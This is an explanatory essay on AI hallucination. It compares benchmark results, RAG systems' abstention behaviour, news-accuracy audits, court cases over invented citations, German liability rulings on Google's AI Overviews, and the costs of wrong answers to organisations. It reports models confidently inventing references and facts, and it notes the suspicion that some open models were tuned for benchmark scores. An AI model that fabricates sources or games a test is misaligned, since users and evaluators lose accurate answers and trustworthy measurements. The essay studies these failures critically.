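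The judging system looks fairly reliable. Two postgraduates marked more than 120 claims by hand, and the system agreed with their consensus on 97% of the references and about 88% of the content. But those claims came from only ten answers, all on research questions.

In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose from one turn of the conversation to the next, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer turned up again later. The model's input for each reply includes the whole conversation so far, along with its own mistakes. In programming the rate fell because the questions grew narrower, from building something to repairing one function. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience consist of separate, single questions, so neither can measure how hallucination rates change during a conversation.

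### Why search fixes references more than content

Fan and colleagues separated the two ways in which a claim on the research questions could fail.

| Model | Bad reference: no search → search | Unsupported content: no search → search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

A search engine returns the titles and addresses of real documents, so a model that copies them correctly will rarely invent a source. To get the content right, the model also has to open the document, find the passage and report it accurately. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved, so they could cite a real paper without having read the relevant part.

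Training data probably contributes as well. A paper's title appears on many web pages, while the details of its findings appear mostly in its full text. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is why models learn names better than contents. They also suggest that programming shows the same pattern, since models invented functions more often than whole packages.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* says Claude's content errors fell much less than its reference errors. That is true proportionally, since search reduced content errors by 65% and reference errors by 82%. But content errors fell more in percentage points, 54 against 32, because Claude's answers contained far more unsupported content before search was added.

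GPT-5.2 Thinking gained less from search, probably because of the sources it chose. It more often retrieved research papers, while Claude cited many more encyclopaedic pages, which are easier to open and to summarise correctly. A developer could therefore lower a model's HalluHard score by steering it towards simpler sources, though this might make the model less useful to specialists.

Search also made no clear difference in some subjects. With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse on legal questions and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

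### Whether the rankings agree

If the Omniscience hallucination rate predicted behaviour in realistic work, the models with the lowest rates should do best on HalluHard. The table shows four models tested on both benchmarks. The HalluHard figures are averages without search, and GPT-5's are for its thinking version.

| Model | Omniscience accuracy | Omniscience hallucination rate | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|
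| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 64.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 79.5% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had by far the lowest Omniscience hallucination rate of the four models (28% in Artificial Analysis's launch announcement) but by far the worst result on HalluHard. Accuracy was a better predictor of the HalluHard ranking. It gave the same order except for the top two models, which are less than two points apart on HalluHard.

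This is awkward for critics of accuracy leaderboards, but the test's format offers a fairly simple explanation. HalluHard asks for a long answer with sources and checks only the claims the model makes, so a model that knows little still has to write something. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far more often on short questions. Haiku seems to be cautious on short questions but not when a user asks for an essay. However, there are only four models, and Haiku accounts for most of the pattern, as the other three are within five points of one another.

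Web search can also change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than Claude Opus 4.5 without search (53.8% to 60.0%, where lower is better) but worse with it (38.2% to 30.2%). A buyer who wanted a research assistant with web access would have chosen the wrong model based on the test without search.

Two open models, Kimi-K2-Thinking (80.1%) and GLM-4.7-Thinking (77.1%), did about as badly as Haiku. The Decoder notes that they usually perform about as well as the leading models on other benchmarks, and suspects that their developers tuned them for scores. That may be so, but a model can also be good at mathematics and programming puzzles while knowing few facts, and HalluHard can't distinguish between the two explanations.

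In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to guess about the obscure ones. The training data contains just enough about an obscure item to prompt a guess, but nothing about an invented one. Tests that rely on invented people or institutions may therefore make a model look more careful than it will be with a little-known case or a minor paper, where a professional is more likely to need that care.

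### Products that answer from a set of documents

Companies often connect a language model to their own files. A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to the model, which writes the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three commercial RAG systems in August 2026. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the systems.

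The researchers collected one web document for each of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified, gave every system the same collection and asked every question three times. When checked, 18 of the documents lacked the fact in question. The researchers kept them in to test whether a system would decline to answer when its documents didn't contain the answer.

| System | Right | Abstained | Right when it answered | Answered when the documents had no answer |
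|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 |
| GPT-5.4, no documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | Not applicable |

Retrieval cut wrong answers from about 56% to between 2% and 3%, a bigger improvement than any change of model described so far. It nearly eliminated hallucination on short questions when the answer was available to retrieve.

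The systems differed mainly in what they did when the answer was missing. Gemini ranks first on accuracy, although it answered in 98% of the cases where it should have declined. With a penalty of 4 for each error, OpenAI's system ranks above Gemini.

In their study, do Rosario and colleagues count any answer to the 18 questions as a violation, even a correct one that the model remembered from training. Gemini gave 20 false answers in 54 attempts, OpenAI's system 6 and CustomGPT.ai's 3. The researchers report that with a penalty of 9, CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini, by 0.65 to 0.59. If the remembered answers are scored as correct, Gemini stays ahead, by about 0.70 to 0.67, so the reversal depends on treating some true statements as errors. There is a case for treating them that way, since a model can't remember the contents of a private contract and would have to invent them, but the researchers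 didn't test private documents.

Judging from the logs, much of CustomGPT.ai's caution seems to have come from how the product was built. Its caution led it to decline about a tenth of the questions that its documents could answer, and 89% of those abstentions came after its search had returned no citations. Gemini's search attached some text on practically every request, and the model nearly always answered, even though the researchers had instructed it to rely on the documents and supplied wording for declining. CustomGPT.ai's system received no such wording, because the platform had no place for it in individual requests.

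Eighteen questions are too few to separate OpenAI's system from CustomGPT.ai's, but the gap between those two and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers used a Flash model for Gemini and switched reasoning off or to its lowest setting for every system, so the results don't show any company's best performance.

### Audits of the chatbots people use

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran one of the largest outside tests, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. According to Popular Information, they used the free default versions and judged the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected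 20% of the answers.

Popular Information compares this with a newspaper that gets 2% of its facts wrong, which it says would not be worth reading. But the 20% figure counts answers with errors, not individual false claims. If each answer contains eight claims, and one answer in five has a single false claim, then 2.5% of all claims are false. By that measure, the assistants' error rate may have been close to the newspaper's rather than ten times higher.

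The EBU's 20% is also close to the 20.6% of GPT-4o answers in which OpenAI's own grader found a major error, and about four times the figure for gpt-5-thinking. The match may be a coincidence. News changes daily, three of the four assistants came from other companies, and a free user may not get a company's best model.

In May 2026 the company Forum AI published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news topics. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30% of the answers contained at least one verifiable factual error, such as a wrong date or number. The share was nearly 36% for answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The same article reports a 90% failure rate for answers about elections, but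 that figure includes bias and poor choice of sources. Forum AI marked the answers using AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time.

The difference between the EBU's 20% and Forum AI's 30% is not evidence that chatbots got worse, because the EBU counted major problems and Forum AI counted any error. The two tests also used different questions and had only two chatbots in common.

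NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, uses harder prompts. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), it tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims then spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. Most people's questions contain no such claims, so the figure doesn't represent ordinary use.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, got a milder result. Its staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks in 2026, and marked the answers to 22 of those questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Much of the difference may be because fact-checkers have covered these long-running topics thoroughly, whereas the claims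 NewsGuard tested were circulating at the time.

The errors Full Fact found were often failures to qualify an answer. Some chatbots presented old figures as current, and several gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. A test like SimpleQA, which covers facts that do not change, would miss the first kind of error.

Daily repetition also exposed corrections that a single audit would miss. In an earlier trial, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models it asked said that an AI-generated picture of an aircraft cabin was real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing the charity's own articles. A chatbot that searches the web can thus improve without any change to the model when somebody publishes a correction, but people who asked before then still have the wrong answer.

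Reliability does not seem to decide which chatbot people use. TechRound reports that when the consumer group Which? scored AI tools on everyday questions, ChatGPT came second from bottom with 64%, although it was the most used tool in the survey. In one question Which? deliberately misstated the annual limit on tax-free savings as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both gave confident advice without correcting the error.

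### The measurement that is missing

The best evidence on whether newer models make fewer false claims comes from tests that put older and newer models through the same procedure. On ChatGPT-like prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 models made fewer false claims than the models they replaced. On HalluHard, which OpenAI did not run, GPT-5.2 had lower hallucination rates than GPT-5 in all four subjects, with and without extended reasoning. The average rate for the thinking versions fell by 17%, and OpenAI's private figures for the same pair of models show 27% fewer false claims. The improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 was therefore real but modest when measured by two quite different methods. No comparable pair of measurements exists for Google or Anthropic.

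Evidence about the size of the gains in use is much weaker. A leading model's error rate can be below 1% or above 50%, depending on the prompts and the denominator, and no one has published the share of ordinary conversations in which a model makes a false statement.

Outside audits can't show a trend either, because the questions, definitions and products keep changing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced on 6 August that new models would replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, three months after the update that was supposed to halve its hallucinations on high-stakes prompts. A yearly audit of "ChatGPT" therefore tests a different system each time. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (June 2026) describes another separate snapshot, an audit of six commercial chatbots.

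A useful series would draw a fresh sample of real conversations at regular intervals, run the current products on it and publish the right, wrong and unanswered shares separously. OpenAI already has most of what this would require. Before releasing GPT-5.5, according to the model's system card, it took conversations representative of recent traffic, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply and labelled the results automatically. The purpose was to estimate how often the model would produce prohibited content, but the same procedure could count false claims and abstentions. An outside auditor could inspect the sample without publishing the conversations. The auditor would have to keep the grader fixed, or regrade the old answers whenever it changed, to avoid another break in the series like the one between OpenAI's two system cards.

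The sample has to be large because major errors are now fairly uncommon in everyday answers. A tester needs about 6,700 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4% in the share with a major error. Asking the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,500, and seventy answers to the same question are better evidence of a model's consistency than of how it handles the range of things people ask.

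## What unreliable answers cost organisations that might adopt AI

For an organisation, the cost of a false answer depends on what the answer is for and how soon somebody notices the mistake. An accuracy score includes neither. Suppose a firm's staff put factual questions to an AI system. A right answer saves 10 minutes of research. A wrong answer that nobody notices costs 300 minutes, because someone later has to trace the mistake and redo the work that relied on it. An abstention costs nothing, since the employee looks up the answer as before. The firm can choose between two systems. (All the numbers are invented.)

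| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Minutes saved per question | Minutes lost per question | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5% | 0% | 9.5 | 15 | −5.5 |
| B | 85% | 1% | 14% | 8.5 | 3 | +5.5 |

An accuracy leaderboard would put A ten points ahead of B, but over 1,000 questions A wastes about 92 hours of staff time, while B saves about as many.

An error here costs 30 times as much as a right answer saves, so the error penalty is 30 and the confidence threshold is about 97%. B declines 14 questions in every hundred. If B is simply a more cautious version of A, then A gets about 10 of those right and 4 wrong. A's 71% success rate on these questions is far below the threshold, so answering them is not worthwhile.

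A becomes the better system if an unnoticed error wastes less than 25 minutes, as it might in a brainstorming session. Abstentions also take a little time, because someone has to type the question and read the refusal, but each one would have to take about 39 minutes to cancel B's gain.

### When checking cancels the gain

The firm could instead have its staff check every answer. We assume for now that a check catches any error, and that the employee then does the research in the usual way. A saves 9.5 minutes per question, minus the time one check takes. B saves 8.5 minutes per question, minus 86% of the time one check takes, because it abstains on the other 14% of questions and leaves nothing to check.

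| Time to check one answer | A, every answer checked | B, every answer checked | B, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | +7.5 | +6.8 | +5.5 |
| 4 minutes | +5.5 | +5.1 | +5.5 |
| 6 minutes | +3.5 | +3.3 | +5.5 |
| 10 minutes | −0.5 | −0.1 | +5.5 |

A's gain disappears if checking takes 9.5 minutes, and B's disappears if it takes just under 10. If checking takes as long as the original research, neither saves any time.

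When a check takes less than four minutes, the firm does best to use A and check every answer, so it would choose correctly if it ranked the systems by accuracy. When a check takes longer, the firm does best to use B and leave its answers unchecked. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide for work that is quick to verify, such as code with a full set of tests, but a poor one when verifying an answer means reading a court judgment or a medical guideline.

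In practice, people checking answers miss some errors. If they miss one in five, A's gain disappears once each check takes 6.5 minutes, and B is the better choice however quick the checks are.

Checking an answer also takes longer when the system's sources don't support it. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the start-up Oumi analysed AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Oumi found 91% of the answers correct, but the linked pages did not support 56% of the correct ones. Anyone checking one of those would have had to start a new search.

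### How often organisations report trouble

*The state of AI in 2025* (2025) reports the results of the consultancy McKinsey's annual AI survey, conducted that summer. Among the 1,753 respondents whose organisations regularly used AI, 51% said their organisation had seen at least one negative consequence, and 30% said it had seen one caused by inaccuracy, the most common cause. Inaccuracy was also the risk that organisations most often worked to reduce, at 54%.

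The 30% is a share of organisations, so it doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong. If one answer in a thousand causes trouble, a company that asks 10,000 questions is almost certain to report a negative consequence, while one that asks 50 probably won't. Companies that use AI more should therefore report more trouble even if their systems are no worse. McKinsey found this pattern among its "high performers", the 109 respondents who attributed more than 5% of their organisation's earnings to AI and described its value as significant. They had deployed twice as many uses of AI as the rest and were more likely to report negative consequences, especially over intellectual property and regulation.

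Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives results from a different McKinsey survey, whose respondents were responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment. The share who considered inaccuracy a relevant risk rose from 60% in 2024 to 74% in 2025, and the share whose organisations were actively reducing it rose from 55% to 71%. According to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the later round covered about 500 organisations and ran from December 2025 to January 2026.

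Only 8% of the organisations in that survey reported an AI incident, the same share as the year before. The two surveys asked different questions, so this figure and the 30% in the other survey don't necessarily conflict. Stanford HAI cites a definition of an incident that requires harm to people, property, rights, communities or critical infrastructure. If an employee has to redo a report because of an invented figure, inaccuracy has caused a problem, but few companies would record it as an incident.

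Concern about inaccuracy rose by 14 percentage points while the share of organisations with a recorded incident stayed the same. The rise may reflect greater use of AI, or publicity about other companies' mistakes. There is better evidence that experience changes behaviour. In the summer 2025 survey, organisations were more likely to be working to mitigate a risk if they had already suffered from it. But "working to mitigate" covers everything from putting a warning at the bottom of a chatbot's window to having a second person read every answer, and these measures differ greatly in cost.

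Most respondents in these surveys also don't do the checking themselves. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, about 72% of those who said how AI affected their own work were executives or senior managers. Of these executives and senior managers, 31% reported any strain from AI, such as stress, mental fatigue or too much AI output to deal with, compared with 47% of middle managers and staff without management duties.

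### Invented citations in court

Courts provide a more public record, because judges write down what went wrong. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps the best-known list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a citation to a nonexistent case. He also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

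The list contained an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 8 May 2026 it had 1,398 cases. Vaquill (2026), a company that writes about the list for risk managers, counted 2,184 in the latest version, dated 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. In 2026 the list grew by about five cases a day both before and after 8 May, roughly three times the average for 2025.

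The newest 50 entries on 8 May give an idea of the usual penalties. Twenty-eight concerned people representing themselves. Courts warned 16 of them and fined none, although some lost an argument or had a motion struck out. Eighteen entries concerned lawyers, and nine of these list a monetary penalty, ranging from $1,000 to $17,200 with a median of $2,500. Courts also struck out briefs, ordered lawyers to take training or tell their clients, and referred some lawyers to their licensing body.

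A lawyer who charges $300 an hour would have to work more than eight hours to cover a $2,500 fine, and answering the court takes further time. The 300 minutes in the invented example is therefore a low estimate of the time lost to this sort of mistake. Clients and opponents can lose time too. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award for relying on authorities that did not exist, which left the parties without a decision.

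Charlotin could identify the AI tool in only four of the 50 entries. Three of those four were products sold to lawyers, two from LexisNexis and one called CoCounsel, so paying for a specialist tool does not remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that search a document collection before answering. It also mentions a change to court rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. Where such a rule applies, a lawyer has to check every citation however reliable the system is, so a more cautious model would save no time on that part of the work.

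#### Why the count is not an error rate

The 2,184 cases don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. They could be a large share of such filings or a tiny one. The growth in cases is just as hard to interpret. If the number of filings prepared with AI doubled while the share with an invented citation fell by a quarter, the number of faulty filings would still rise by half.

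The numerator is also incomplete. A faulty filing is listed only if a judge or an opponent notices the invention, the court discusses it in a decision and somebody alerts Charlotin to the decision. The list therefore omits invented citations that lawyers catch before filing and those that nobody notices. Detection is likely to improve as courts learn what to look for and as automated reference checkers, including one Charlotin developed, become more common. The count could then rise even if lawyers made fewer mistakes.

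Finally, a single case can involve several errors. Some entries have one invented citation and others have nine. Some involve a false quotation from a real case or a misleading account of what it decided, and these errors take longer to detect than a case that does not exist. The list is good evidence that these errors reach courts regularly and that courts punish them, but not that models are getting worse or that one product is more reliable than another.

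### Who pays when an answer harms someone else

In the court cases, judges usually held the person who used the AI responsible for the mistake, but some German courts have held the company that supplied the answer responsible instead. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich issued an injunction against Google over AI Overviews that linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant, which is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly liable because it composes new statements in its overviews instead of listing other people's.

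The Decoder reports that the system had mixed up the publishers with other companies that had bad reputations. One overview began with the claim that a publisher was known for dubious business practices, although none of the linked pages connected it with those companies. Google argued that users could check the sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this, partly because the overview read as a complete statement with no hint that it might be unreliable. It added that the feature would lose much of its benefit if people generally regarded it as unreliable. Buyers face the same checking problem, since a summary saves little time if every reader has to verify it.

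The temporary order carried fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land. Google said the overwhelming majority of its overviews were accurate and that the decision was not final. Google announced an appeal but settled before a higher court could rule, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*.

Other German courts have taken different positions:

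- **Hamburg.** In September 2025 a court attributed an overview's invented customer complaints to Google. As etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports, Google was not liable for every slip, but it had to act once the company concerned had shown that the claim was false.
- **Berlin.** In June 2026 a court treated AI Overviews as a new format for search results and found no trademark infringement. The overview in that case had accurately repeated what other websites said.
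- **Aachen.** In September 2026 a court followed Munich after Google's AI Mode attached another man's criminal proceedings to a local doctor. Google had declined to act on the doctor's complaint. The court issued the order without first hearing from Google, which can still challenge it.

Search Engine Journal concludes that the law remains unsettled because the Munich case never reached a higher court. But Vetrugno points to a May 2026 decision in which the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on competition law and allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

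Liability of this kind works like an error penalty, since a system that abstains cannot defame anyone. But it covers only a small share of false answers. A wrong date in a market report harms the reader, who cannot sue for defamation because the error did not damage their reputation. The Munich approach also gives developers a reason to be especially careful with claims about named people and companies, and a general accuracy score would not reveal that extra care.

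Vetrugno goes further, arguing that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for what the system produces. That may be right, but the Munich court relied partly on Google's sole control of the system and its algorithms. A shop that puts another firm's chatbot on its website controls much less. If courts hold the shop liable, it will pay for errors caused by the chatbot's tendency to guess, which the shop did not choose and may be unable to change.

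### The legal duty to declare accuracy

The European Union's AI Act will require suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to publish accuracy figures. Under Article 15, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their life, and their instructions for use must state their accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 adds that the instructions must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy.

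Neither article defines accuracy by a formula or requires a supplier to report errors separately from abstentions. If the two systems in the invented example were high-risk, A's supplier could declare 95% and B's 85%, and a buyer comparing the documents would be misled just as a leaderboard reader would. B's supplier could also declare its 1% error rate, but A's would have little reason to declare its 5%. Under Article 15, the European Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could cover the shares of correct answers, errors and abstentions.

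These duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

Even then, many of the uses discussed here will fall outside Article 15. A tool that helps a judge research the law counts as high-risk, but one that helps a lawyer do the same generally doesn't. A general chatbot that answers an employee's questions is not high-risk just because the employee relies on it.

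### Growing use and other obstacles

If false answers were a serious barrier to adoption in general, use should have stalled. McKinsey's latest annual survey had 1,719 participants in May and June 2026. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, compare its results with the previous year's:

| Respondents' organisations | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI regularly in at least one business function | 88% | 89% |
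| Use AI in three or more functions | 51% | 56% |
| Are scaling AI across the organisation (of those that use it) | 38% | 44% |
| Are scaling agents, revenue of $1 billion or more | 27% | 40% |
| Are scaling agents, smaller revenue | 22% | 22% |

This is strong evidence against the idea that hallucination keeps companies away from AI altogether. It is weaker evidence about how much they rely on AI's answers, because a company can expand its use of AI by giving it more work in which mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, such as drafting advertising slogans.

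Wider use of AI does not always bring a financial return. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's earnings, about the same share as in 2025. Time spent checking and correcting AI output could account for some of that gap, as could the price of the systems or employees having no profitable use for the time they save. Tinkoff and colleagues put more weight on companies' failure to redesign their work around AI, and one co-author argues that the limiting factor is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change.

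Cost is a clearer obstacle, because respondents reported its effect on what they did. About 20% said operating costs, including the charge for each piece of text a model processes, had constrained their organisation's use of AI. A comparable figure for inaccuracy would be the share of organisations that had dropped or restricted a project because of wrong answers, which would be much better evidence than the share that consider inaccuracy a risk.

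Stanford HAI reports that 62% of respondents named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to using AI agents at full scale. Fewer named technical limitations (38%), regulatory uncertainty (38%), gaps in tools for controlling AI (36%), limited budgets (34%) or unclear business value (32%). False output could come under several of these headings, but "security and risk" also covers leaked data and agents that exceed their authority, so the 62% doesn't measure concern about hallucination. Stanford HAI's respondents most often named a lack of knowledge and training (59%) as an obstacle to responsible AI measures, which include work on accuracy.

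Even if models got better at abstaining when unsure, many organisations would still have other reasons to hold back from adopting AI. But some of those reasons are connected with abstention, because checking adds to the cost of every answer and staff need skill and training to do it well.

### Whether buyers' own tests correct the incentive

A buyer can avoid the leaderboard's flaw by testing systems on its own questions and counting errors separately. In the earlier example of two competing developers, at least 29 in 100 buyers had to check for errors before one developer would benefit from abstaining while the other guessed.

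Public figures on the reliability of AI models are patchy. Stanford HAI compared the results that developers had published for seven leading models. Almost all the developers reported scores on tests of general ability, but most scores were missing for tests of safety and responsible AI, which Stanford HAI takes to include SimpleQA. Buyers who want to know how often a particular model is wrong may therefore have to find out for themselves.

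Detecting a difference in error rates takes more questions than a typical trial might include. Suppose the firm in the invented example tries both systems on 50 questions. There is nearly a one-in-five chance that A will make no more errors than B, even though A's true error rate is five times as high. The firm would need about 280 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If researching each correct answer takes 10 minutes, preparing the test would take about 47 hours, and using B would save that much time after roughly 500 questions. A bank could easily justify the work, but a three-person law firm might not, and either would have to repeat the test when the supplier changed the model.

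High-stakes work needs even larger tests. A system that answers 300 questions without error could still plausibly have an error rate of 1%. In the invented example, that rate would waste an average of three minutes per question.

Testing also helps only if the buyer scores a wrong answer lower than an admission of uncertainty. A company that gives each system one point per right answer and picks the highest scorer has built a private accuracy leaderboard. McKinsey's surveys give some reason for hope, since high performers are more likely than other organisations to have decided when a person must validate a model's output. An organisation that has decided this has at least considered the consequences of a mistake. But validation happens after the purchase, and it can weaken the pressure on developers to reduce guessing. If staff check every answer quickly and well, a model that guesses but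 gets more answers right is the better buy.

Where checking answers is slow, a private test can lead a buyer to choose the more cautious system, but it has less effect on what developers build than a public ranking does. Everyone can see when a model loses first place in a ranking, but a developer that loses a contract because its model guessed too often may never learn why unless the buyer shares the results.
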